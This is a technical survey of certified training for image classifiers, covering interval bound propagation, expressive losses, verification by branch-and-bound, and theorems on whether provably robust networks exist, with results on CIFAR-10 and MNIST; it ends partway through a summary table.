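# Expressive losses in certified training and the trade-off between standard and verified robust accuracy

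## Robust classification, verification and certified training

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input leave the network's prediction unchanged. Certified networks misclassify far more unmodified images than networks trained for accuracy alone. Much of the recent work on reducing these errors concerns the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and in particular "expressive" losses, which use one parameter to move between an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the worst error that a small change can cause. The network's architecture, the proof method and the training procedure could also account for some of the lost accuracy.

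An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice can flip that prediction, and an attacker can find them quickly with the same kind of gradient computation that trained the network. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the history of defences against them as a game of cat and mouse: training on single-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, defenders responded with defensive distillation, and attackers then broke that too. A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated set will flip the prediction, whichever attack produces it. Some certificates hold only with high probability, and the main example is randomised smoothing, which averages the predictions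 on many noisy copies of the input. Certified training in the sense used here aims at deterministic certificates, which come from computing guaranteed bounds through the network.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class, but does not show that the predicted class is right or that nobody tampered with the image beforehand. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same class would earn a certificate everywhere. Because the true labels are known in benchmarks, verified robust accuracy can require both that the network classifies an image correctly and that the verifier proves the whole surrounding region gets the same class. A certificate for small pixel changes also does not cover other manipulations, such as rotating the image.

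### The worst-case loss and its two substitutes

The set of permitted changes is nearly always an ℓ∞ ball. For an image x and a perturbation radius ε, it contains every image x′ in which no single value differs from its original by more than ε:

C(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j }

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value change independently by up to eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the region is a box in 3,072 dimensions.

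Let y be the correct class and f the network. The logit difference for another class i is

zᵢ(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_i(x′),

the margin by which the correct class beats class i. The network is robust at x exactly when all these margins stay positive at every point of C(x, ε). Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends only on the margins:

L = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(−zᵢ))

The loss L falls as any margin grows. Robust training would ideally minimise the worst-case loss, the maximum of L over C(x, ε), averaged over the training images, as Madry and colleagues formulated it in 2018. Computing that maximum exactly is as hard as deciding whether the network is robust, which is NP-hard, and the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Training therefore needs a substitute, such as a lower or upper bound on the maximum.

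The adversarial loss is the loss at a point found by an attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size η, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips any value that has left the box back to its edge. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), the main source for the losses discussed here, used eight PGD steps of size ε/4 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and one FGSM step from a random starting point in most of its other experiments. Because the attack returns a point inside the box, the adversarial loss is a lower bound on the maximum loss there, and a low value could result from either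 a robust network or a weak attack.

For the verified loss, one first computes for each wrong class a number z̲ᵢ that the margin zᵢ provably never falls below anywhere in the region, and then puts these numbers into the cross-entropy in place of the margins. Since the loss rises whenever a margin shrinks, the result is an upper bound, and

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

A high verified loss may mean that the network is fragile or that the bounds are loose. The loss can be loose even when the bound on each margin is exact, because it combines the minimum margins as if one image attained them all. For example, the margins against "cat" and "truck" may reach their minima at different points of the region.

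### Interval bound propagation

The method that requires the least computation to get z̲ᵢ is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, layer by layer from input to output. De Palma and colleagues give the procedure for a network that alternates linear layers, with weights Wₖ and biases bₖ, and an increasing activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They fold the subtraction of logits into the last linear layer, so the network outputs the margins.

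At the first layer the input box gives

u₁ = W₁x + ε|W₁|**1** + b₁
l₁ = W₁x − ε|W₁|**1** + b₁

where |W₁| holds the absolute values of the weights and **1** is a vector of ones. These bounds are exact for each neuron taken singly: the extreme case is the one in which every pixel moves by ε in the direction that its weight makes most harmful. For each later layer, split the weights into their positive part Wₖ⁺ and their negative part Wₖ⁻. Then

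uₖ = Wₖ⁺ ReLU(uₖ₋₁) + Wₖ⁻ ReLU(lₖ₋₁) + bₖ
lₖ = Wₖ⁺ ReLU(lₖ₋₁) + Wₖ⁻ ReLU(uₖ₋₁) + bₖ

An input's upper and lower bounds contribute to the output's upper and lower bounds respectively when the weight is positive, and swap roles when it is negative, because a larger input then lowers the output. The lower bounds at the last layer are the z̲ᵢ. With a small rearrangement, the whole computation takes about as much compute as running the network twice, so it is practical at every training step.

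The weakness of IBP lies in treating neurons as if they could take their extreme values independently. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

On this interval, both ReLUs receive non-negative inputs and leave them unchanged, so the output is (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x. IBP computes bounds layer by layer, which gives [1, 2] for the first neuron and [0, 1] for the second. The output layer subtracts the second neuron from the first, so IBP's lower bound is 1 − 1 = 0 and its upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. The output can't reach 0 because the first neuron is at its minimum only when x = 0, and the second is at its maximum only when x = 1.

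Another network, with zero weights and an output bias of 1, computes the same function on the interval, and its IBP bounds, [1, 1], are exact. The precision of IBP therefore depends on a network's particular weights and layers, and can differ greatly between two networks that agree on every input. Certified training is possible because training can search for weights that make these quickly computed bounds tight. This search plausibly also reduces accuracy, since the weights that give tight IBP bounds need not be the ones that classify best.

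The looseness of interval bounds compounds in a deep network because each linear layer multiplies the widths of the incoming intervals by the absolute values of its weights, so contributions that would cancel in an ordinary forward pass add up. Modern training pipelines start from small initial weights to keep the bounds from exploding, and gradually raise the perturbation radius from zero to its target during a phase called ramp-up.

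### Incomplete verification and branch-and-bound

Verification after training can use a method that is much slower and more precise than the bounds used in training. IBP can also serve as an incomplete verifier. If all the z̲ᵢ are positive, the network is robust at that image. If any is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because there may be an adversarial example or the bound may be too loose to exclude one. For example, if the output of the two-neuron network above were a margin, its true value would be 1 throughout, but IBP's lower bound of 0 would not be enough to prove robustness.

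Branch-and-bound removes the ambiguity by dividing the problem. Cutting the interval from 0 to 1 in half and running IBP on each half tightens the bounds to [0.5, 1.5] both times, which is enough for a proof. Halving the input range is impractical in 3,072 dimensions, so verifiers for image networks usually split neurons instead. They pick a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and create one subproblem in which it is non-negative and another in which it is non-positive. Within each subproblem that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. The verifier bounds both subproblems, discards those whose margins are provably positive, and splits the rest again. It also runs attacks, because a single successful adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that image. The method always reaches an answer given unlimited time, but the number of subproblems can double with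 every split, so in practice it runs under a time limit. De Palma and colleagues tried two fast verifiers first and then allowed branch-and-bound up to 1,800 seconds per image. Images that run out of time count as not verified.

One network can therefore have several verified accuracies, depending on the verification method. De Palma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 2/255 with CC-IBP, an expressive loss, giving the IBP bounds a weight of only 0.01. IBP alone verified 0.00% of the test images. The better of IBP and CROWN, a tighter method that encloses each activation between two linear functions, verified 52.37%, and branch-and-bound verified 63.78%. The results differed much less for a network trained at 8/255 with a weight of 0.5 on the IBP bounds. IBP alone and the better of IBP and CROWN both verified 34.02%, and branch-and-bound verified 35.27%.

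Verified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images at which a network is robust, while adversarial accuracy, the share that survives an attack, is an upper bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained published configurations and measured both. A network trained for 2/255 with MTL-IBP, another expressive loss, had 50.09% verified accuracy using CROWN and 68.76% adversarial accuracy. A stronger verifier or attack could narrow this gap of almost 19 points. At 8/255 the two figures were 32.33% and 38.06%, so a perfect verifier could have raised verified accuracy by at most about six points.

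### CNN7 and the benchmarks

Nearly all the comparisons use one architecture, CNN7, a plain seven-layer network. It has five convolutional layers, which slide 3 × 3 filters over the image, followed by a linear layer of 512 units and a linear output layer. The first two convolutional layers have 64 filters each, and the other three have 128 each. Every layer except the last has a ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's values using statistics of the current batch of images. On CIFAR-10 the network has about 17 million weights, nearly all of them in the first linear layer. Kaulen and colleagues call CNN7 the de facto standard. Using a fixed architecture makes losses comparable, but most of the evidence on losses then comes from a single kind of network.

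The datasets are standard in computer vision. The radii in the table are those De Palma and colleagues used, with pixel values scaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training / evaluation images | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale, handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
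| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 1/255 |
| Downscaled ImageNet (ImageNet64) | 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 / 50,000 | 1/255 |

MNIST is a poor benchmark for comparing methods, because several of them reach 93% to 94% verified accuracy even at radius 0.3. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the best certified networks keep about 80% standard accuracy at radius 2/255 but little more than 50% at 8/255.

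### The gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the common reference for adversarial accuracy. It scores models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks, which work with and without access to the model's internals respectively (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., *RobustBench*, 2020). An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 (a residual network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width) has 94.78% standard accuracy on the leaderboard and 0.00% under attack. Other ordinarily trained networks do better on clean images, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 99.50% as the best on record. Bunzel also reviewed the 98 adversarially trained models that the leaderboard lists for this radius. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 with a technique called MeanSparse, has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

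Certified networks are far below this. In the 2026 retuning by Kaulen and colleagues, CNN7 networks trained with IBP or MTL-IBP reach about 35% verified accuracy and standard accuracy in the low fifties.

| Training | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Verified (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | RobustBench |
| Adversarial | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 | unknown | Bunzel |
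| IBP | CNN7 | 50.98 | – | 35.35 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | CNN7 | 54.18 | – | 35.27 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| Certified, non-ReLU | SortNet | 54.84 | – | 40.39 | De Palma and colleagues |

(The verified figure for ordinary training follows from the column before it, since no verifier can prove robustness at an image where an attack succeeds.)

The 75% and 35% figures measure different things, but this explains little of the gap between them. The 75.28% is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower, and nobody has a matching lower bound because proofs for adversarially trained networks do not finish in feasible time. Certified networks still do far worse when both kinds are measured by attacks: the retrained MTL-IBP network at this radius had an adversarial accuracy of only 38.06%.

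The networks also differ in architecture and training data, not only in their loss. CNN7 has seven layers, while the leaderboard's best model has 94. De Palma and colleagues trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random flips and crops, while many of the strongest adversarially trained models used additional data, which can make a large difference. In the RobustBench list from late 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.87% when trained with extra data and 57.14% without it. SortNet, whose architecture makes it robust to ℓ∞ changes by design, has a verified accuracy about five points higher than the ReLU networks, which suggests that verified accuracy does not depend on the loss alone. The certified figures are also somewhat inflated, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. Their results got worse when they tuned on held-out training images instead.

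### Four questions behind one number

A verified accuracy of 35% could have four different causes, and much of the disagreement about expressive losses comes from confusing them. The two toy networks are enough to distinguish these causes. Suppose each network outputs the margin of the correct class in a two-class problem.

The first question is whether any network of the permitted kind classifies the data correctly over all the perturbation regions. In the toy case one does, since the margin is 1 everywhere. But if two images from different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, their regions overlap, and no classifier, neural network or otherwise, can be correct throughout both.

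Whether a network's robustness can be proved depends on the verifier as well as the network. For example, the constant network and the two-neuron network are equally robust, but interval bound propagation (IBP) proves robustness only for the constant network, while branch-and-bound proves it for both.

The two toy networks have the same adversarial loss, log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31, because they give the same outputs at every point that an attack could return. The verified loss computed with IBP is also 0.31 for the constant network, but it is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the two-neuron network. Minimising the verified loss therefore favours the constant network, while minimising the adversarial loss favours neither. With real data, favouring networks on which IBP is tight may conflict with accuracy, if those networks are not the ones that separate the classes well.

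Lastly, training may not reach the network with the lowest loss. Depending on its starting point and schedule, gradient descent can end at a poor solution even when a better one with a lower loss exists. De Palma and colleagues discuss a case on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255. In 2021, Fan and Li trained a network in stages using a loss equivalent to MTL-IBP, with equal weights on its adversarial and verified parts, and IBP verified 26.22% of the test images. De Palma and colleagues got about 34.6% with the same weights, using ordinary end-to-end training and a specialised initialisation and regularisation. They attribute the difference to the training procedure. The results come from two separate implementations, so the comparison is not fully controlled, but the gap of about eight points under nominally the same loss is larger than most of the gaps between different losses at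 this radius.

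## Theorems on whether a provably robust network exists

No classifier can be robust on two differently labelled images whose perturbation regions overlap, so the distances between classes limit the robustness of any network. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each dataset, they found the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels, and the smallest between a test image and a training image with a different label.

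| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

A value above 1 in the last column means that the perturbation regions of different classes do not overlap. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of differently labelled training images differs by about 54/255 at some pixel value, and a radius of 8/255 requires a difference of more than 16/255. MNIST also meets the condition at the larger radius of 0.3, which requires a distance above 0.6.

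There are a few exceptions. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, including a picture that appears twice with different labels, and they found three such duplicated pictures in Restricted ImageNet. A large difference at one pixel is also enough to put two images far apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so classes can be well separated by this measure and still be very hard to tell apart.

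Yang and colleagues use the separation between classes to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Their proof assumes that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier computes the distance from its input to the nearest possible image of each class and predicts the class with the smallest distance. An image of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. By the triangle inequality, changing the image by at most ε changes each of these distances by at most ε. The distance to class y is then at most ε, and the others are at least 2r − ε, so the prediction stays correct whenever ε is below r.

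To find the "nearest possible image", the classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class. If it has only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is robust on the training set but may do badly on new images. The distances in the table also come from samples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classes might lie closer together. They argue that such close pairs of images must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

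The theorem counters an earlier argument that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution on which every highly accurate classifier has low accuracy under attack. In their example, one feature gives the correct label most of the time, and many weaker features follow overlapping bell curves centred at r or −r. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in this distribution are not separated, and that the conflict appears only at radii of at least 2r, which is far larger than the radii in the benchmarks.

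Yang and colleagues also looked for actual networks with the property by training standard architectures with access to the test images, using a loss that adds an adversarial loss to the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a WideResNet-40-10 reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% adversarial accuracy. Trained with the same loss but without the test images, it reached 83.87% standard accuracy and 41.75% adversarial accuracy. The architecture can therefore represent a function that withstands attack on nearly all the test images, although nobody has proved that this network is robust. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. As evidence, they show that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised adversarial test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% for one of the methods they tried.

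### How large a robust network must be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, start from the same separation but reach a different diagnosis. They find that the number of weights a ReLU network needs depends heavily on whether it must be robust only on its training images or also on new ones.

Fitting the training data robustly takes relatively few weights. Li and colleagues consider N training points with d input values each, in two classes at least 2r apart, and a perturbation radius below r/2. They prove that some ReLU network with on the order of N · d weights, up to logarithmic factors, classifies every point correctly throughout its perturbation region. They also prove that some such datasets require at least on the order of √(N · d) weights. Fitting the points without robustness takes only about √N weights.

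For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so the lower bound is of the order of 12,000 weights and the upper bound of the order of 150 million. CNN7 has about 17 million, which falls between them, so the theorems do not establish whether a network of its size can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, let alone one with its convolutional structure. The comparison is rough because both bounds leave out constants and the theorem is for two classes.

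The results on new images are far more negative. Li and colleagues show that for some pairs of well-separated classes, the robust test error of any ReLU network stays above a fixed constant unless the number of weights grows exponentially with d. This holds even when a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly and an efficient algorithm can therefore learn to classify the unmodified data.

The proof places one point at each of the K^(d−1) positions of a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, where K is the largest whole number not above 1/(2r). In the last coordinate, each point is slightly above or slightly below 1/2, and its side determines its label. The hyperplane at 1/2 classifies every point correctly, but a robust classifier can't use it because each point's perturbation region crosses it. A robust classifier must give each point's label to the spot on the hyperplane directly above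 or below the point. Since the labels were arbitrary, networks of the given size would have to be able to produce almost any combination of labels on K^(d−1) spots. The largest number of points on which a family of networks can produce every combination is called its VC dimension. For ReLU networks it grows only polynomially with the number of weights, so the number of weights must be exponential in d. The same argument works for any model whose VC dimension is polynomial in its number of parameters.

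With CIFAR-10's minimum distance of 0.212, K is 4, and the grid has 4^3071 points, a number with 1,849 digits. The theorem shows that separation, even together with a simple rule for the unmodified data, does not guarantee a small robust network. Natural images do not form such a grid, so the theorem does not rule one out for CIFAR-10.

To model real images more closely, Li and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth surface whose dimension k is much lower than the input dimension d. They cite evidence that k is roughly ten for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. The sufficient network size is then exponential in about k · log d instead of d. However, this result defines robustness only over perturbed inputs that also lie on the surface. Most points in an ℓ∞ box do not, because changing pixels independently produces noise not found in natural images. The improved bound therefore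 does not cover the perturbations considered in certified training.

They also give a lower bound of order (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2) for the worst surfaces and classes. For MNIST, with a distance of 2r = 0.737, d = 784 and k = 10, the quantity in brackets is about 6.5, which puts the bound far below a single weight. So although the bound is exponential in k, it rules out no network size at MNIST's dimensions and distances.

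Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks rather than from the training algorithms. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images, but this does not refute the conjecture, because being robust on images seen in training only requires fitting a finite set, which both groups agree is feasible. Neither group shows whether a network of moderate size can be robust on unseen images. Other papers explain the low accuracy differently. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) emphasises the amount of training data, and *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network trained for ordinary accuracy learns simple features that are easy to fit and ignores the more complex robust ones.

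### Networks on which interval bounds are tight

A robust network is useful for certification only if the verifier can prove its robustness. In 2019 the best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 32.04%, and it was unclear whether certified training with IBP could ever do much better. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that the looseness of interval bounds is not an obstacle in principle. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive tolerance. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the set, the bounds IBP computes on the network are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A single point is also a box, so the network's outputs are within δ of f. The result also holds for tighter convex relaxations.

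The construction cuts f into horizontal slices. Each slice has height δ/2 and records how far f rises within its band: zero where f is below the band, the full height where f is above it. A small network approximates each slice, and the sum of these networks approximates f. IBP's error stays small for two reasons:

- Every slice network ends by clipping its output, so IBP can never put it outside its own band of height δ/2.
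- On a given box, IBP is exact for every slice that f clearly stays above or below. At most four slices remain uncertain, two near the minimum of f and two near its maximum, so each bound is off by at most δ.

To make IBP exact for the other slices, Baader, Mirman and Vechev build each slice network as a clipped sum of bumps, functions that equal 1 on some rectangle of a fine grid and fall quickly to 0 outside it. Some bumps cover more than one grid cell, so that any box on which f is clearly above the slice lies entirely inside one of them. That bump contributes exactly 1, the others contribute at least 0, and clipping brings the total back to exactly 1. If every bump covered only a single cell, each would vary between 0 and 1 on a box spanning several cells, and the lower bounds would add up to 0. The construction needs an enormous number of bumps, because the number of rectangles in a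 grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to nearly all activation functions in use. The proof only requires that the activation can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off on both sides. The sigmoid already has this shape, and so does ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number turns such a function into nearly a step, and Wang and colleagues combine these near-steps into bumps.

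Together with the separation result, this shows that a robust network exists and that its robustness can, in principle, be proved. If the classes are more than 2ε apart everywhere, a continuous function can equal 1 on all the perturbation regions of one class and 0 on those of the others. If we take one such function per class as the logits, some network approximates them closely enough for IBP to prove robustness at every possible image. Any such network is also robust, so the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues applies to it for the worst-case data.

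Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can build these networks in general. They consider estimating the range of a given network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 1/2 or more this is trivial, because one can always answer 1/2. With any smaller tolerance it is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, because networks can imitate logical formulas. For inputs X and Y that are 0 or 1, a step function applied to X + Y − 1.5 computes "X and Y", and applied to X + Y − 0.5 it computes "X or Y". Whether the output can get near 1 then depends on whether some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. If a fast procedure could turn any network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds, running IBP once on the new network's whole input range would give the range of the original, and so solve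 the hard problem quickly.

This result concerns the worst case of translating an existing network. In certified training, any network that classifies the data well will do, since there is no fixed function to imitate. Some of these networks may be much easier to find than an IBP-friendly copy of a given network.

### A training set that IBP can verify completely

A much weaker condition is enough for a finite training set. If training images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, there is a ReLU network that IBP proves robust on every training image at radius ε.

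This follows from the theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev. The perturbation regions of each class form a finite union of closed boxes, and the unions for different classes do not touch. So for each class k there is a continuous function that is 1 on the regions of class k and 0 on all the others. One such function is the distance to the other classes' regions divided by the sum of that distance and the distance to class k's regions. Applying the theorem to each of these functions with δ = 1/4 gives a network for each logit. On any training region, IBP's lower bound for the correct logit is then at least 3/4 and its upper bound for the others is at most 1/4, so every margin is provably at least 1/2.

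One can also write such a network down directly, which gives an idea of its size. Let t be the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, minus 2ε. For each training image xᵢ, with values xᵢⱼ, define the bump

φᵢ(x) = ReLU( 1 − (1/t) Σⱼ [ ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ − ε) + ReLU(xᵢⱼ − ε − xⱼ) ] )

The inner ReLUs measure how far each value of x lies outside the perturbation region of xᵢ. On this region, IBP gives exactly 0 for all of them and therefore exactly 1 for the bump. On the region of an image with a different label, at least one value lies outside by t or more, so the sum is at least t and IBP gives exactly 0 for the bump. If the logit of each class is the sum of the bumps of its training images, IBP proves a margin of at least 1 on every training region.

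The network has two hidden layers and about 4 · N · d weights, the same order as Li and colleagues' bound for fitting the data robustly, whether or not the robustness can be proved. CIFAR-10 meets the condition at 8/255, with t ≈ 0.149. A network with about 600 million weights, roughly 36 times the size of CNN7, can therefore classify all 50,000 training images correctly and be verified by IBP on all of them.

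Multiplying the logits by a constant m multiplies the proven margins by m, so the verified loss on each training image is at most log(1 + 9e^(−m)), which approaches zero as m grows. Accuracy and a low verified loss therefore don't conflict on the training set if the network can be this large. If the verified training loss stays high for CNN7, the cause must be the network's size or structure, or the way it was trained.

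However, such a network amounts to a lookup table and is useless on new images. Nearly every test image differs from every training image by far more than the width of the bumps, so all ten logits are zero. A network can therefore be provably robust on the training set without learning anything about the classes.

### Three points that IBP cannot fully certify

The main negative theorem is in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). The paper considers three points on a line, with label +1 at 0 and label −1 at −2 and 2, and networks with a single output whose sign is the prediction. It proves that no ReLU network of any size or shape is "completely provable" on these points.

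Completeness here requires IBP to succeed at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. A network that computes 1 − |x|, for example, is robust at all these radii, because the function is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. But if the network computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), IBP's bounds on the interval from −ε to ε are 1 − 2ε and 1. IBP then proves the middle point robust only for radii below 1/2, although its true robust radius is 1.

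The theorem is that IBP can't verify any other network at every radius below 1 either. The output must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it is exactly 0 at −1, and by the same reasoning at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove a lemma that if a network takes the same value at two points, IBP's bounds include that value on some smaller interval strictly between them. Here, that is an interval strictly between −1 and 1 on which the bounds include 0. Some radius below 1 covers this interval, so the proof fails at that radius.

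They prove the lemma by going through the operations that make up a network, and addition produces the imprecision. Suppose two quantities add up to 0 at both ends of an interval, as 1 + (−1) at one end and (−1) + 1 at the other. IBP keeps only the range of each quantity, from −1 to 1. The pair (0, 0), which also sums to 0, therefore lies well inside the box of pairs that IBP allows, whatever the network does between the two ends.

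The bumps from the previous construction show that the theorem excludes little. For any fixed ε below 1, adding the bump at 0 and subtracting the other two gives a network that IBP proves robust at radius ε. The weights contain the factor 1/t, where t = 2 − 2ε for these three points, so the factor is 5 at a radius of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. A single network that is robust at every radius below 1 would have to jump from −1 to +1 at one point, which no continuous function can do.

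Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on real datasets. That seems too strong, because the theorem only concerns what happens as the radius approaches half the smallest distance between classes. The benchmarks fix one radius in advance, and it is well below that limit. The CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about 30% of the limit, and even the MNIST radius of 0.3 is only 81% of it.

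Their other theorem does hold at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove all the points robust for any such network once there are at least 2/α + 5 of them (rounding 2/α up). At a radius of 0.1, this means 25 points. To reverse direction at every point, the network needs more and more ReLUs to cancel the slopes of earlier ones. Each ReLU stays active beyond the point where it turns on, so the slopes accumulate. They cancel in the true output, but IBP adds up their absolute values, and its bounds become too wide near one end of the row. One hidden layer is always enough to classify points on a line robustly if the robustness doesn't have to be provable. With two hidden layers, IBP can prove the bump network robust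 for any number of alternating points at any fixed radius below 1.

### Exact bounds from tighter relaxations

IBP is the loosest of the common relaxations, so tighter ones might escape these limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) compared the relaxations by a stricter standard than approximation. The network must equal a given function exactly, and the relaxation's bounds on the network must equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. They asked which continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, have at least one such network.

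The relaxations differ in how they enclose a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, uses one line below the ReLU's graph and one above. The triangle relaxation uses two lines below and one above, which is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs of a layer jointly, which captures dependencies between their values. The results for functions of one variable are below.

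| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly / CROWN | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

IBP cannot give exact bounds even for a network that computes |x|, which takes the same value on both sides of zero. It can for monotone functions, because they can be built from clipped steps that IBP bounds exactly. For convex functions, the triangle relaxation is also exact for more networks than DeepPoly. In the standard one-layer form, each ReLU can be active to the left or to the right of its kink. The triangle relaxation is exact for every combination of these choices, so the number of suitable networks grows exponentially with the number of kinks, while DeepPoly is exact for only one of them.

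With two inputs, no relaxation that treats each neuron separately can give exact bounds even for the maximum of two numbers. For example, max(x, y) equals y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y both range from 0 to 1, x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU from above by a line that has height 1/2 at x − y = 0. At x = y = 1 the relaxation therefore allows an output of 3/2, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for the maximum gives exact bounds either. Any finite ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions on which it is linear, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighborhood in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. In that neighborhood, the triangle relaxation is at least as precise on a network of the simple form above as on the original network,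 so the original can't be exact either.

The failure is remarkable for such a simple function, whose exact bounds are obvious because the maximum is largest when both inputs are. However, the error shrinks in proportion to the box, and for y + ReLU(x − y) on a box with sides of 2 · 8/255 it is about 0.03. This is harmless for a classifier with larger margins, though errors from many neurons can add up.

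Multi-neuron relaxations remove this error. A relaxation that takes the exact convex hull of a whole hidden layer together with the network's inputs is exact for any network with one hidden layer, because the output is linear on that hull and a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. This covers the maximum of two numbers, and it is why Baader, Müller and colleagues can express every piecewise linear function of one variable exactly. With more inputs, some piecewise linear functions need a second hidden layer, and their theorem does not extend to those.

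A relaxation can lose precision between layers even when it is exact within each layer. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the first layer compute r₁ = ReLU(x) and r₂ = ReLU(−x). One of the two is always 0, so the smaller of them, which a second layer computes as r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂), is 0 for every x. The possible pairs (r₁, r₂) include (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their convex hull also contains the midpoint (1/2, 1/2). The analysis of the second layer starts from that hull and therefore gives an upper bound of 1/2 instead of 0. Enclosing both layers jointly would give the exact bound here, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of neurons. The example shows imprecision only for this network, since a network with zero weights computes the same function and has exact bounds.

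### Approximate, exact and complete

The positive and negative theorems are compatible because they ask for different things.

| Result | What the bounds must achieve | On which regions | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baader, Mirman and Vechev; Wang and colleagues | Approximate: within a chosen δ > 0 of the true range | All boxes | Yes, for every continuous function |
| Training-set corollary | Positive margins | One box per training image, with gaps between classes | Yes |
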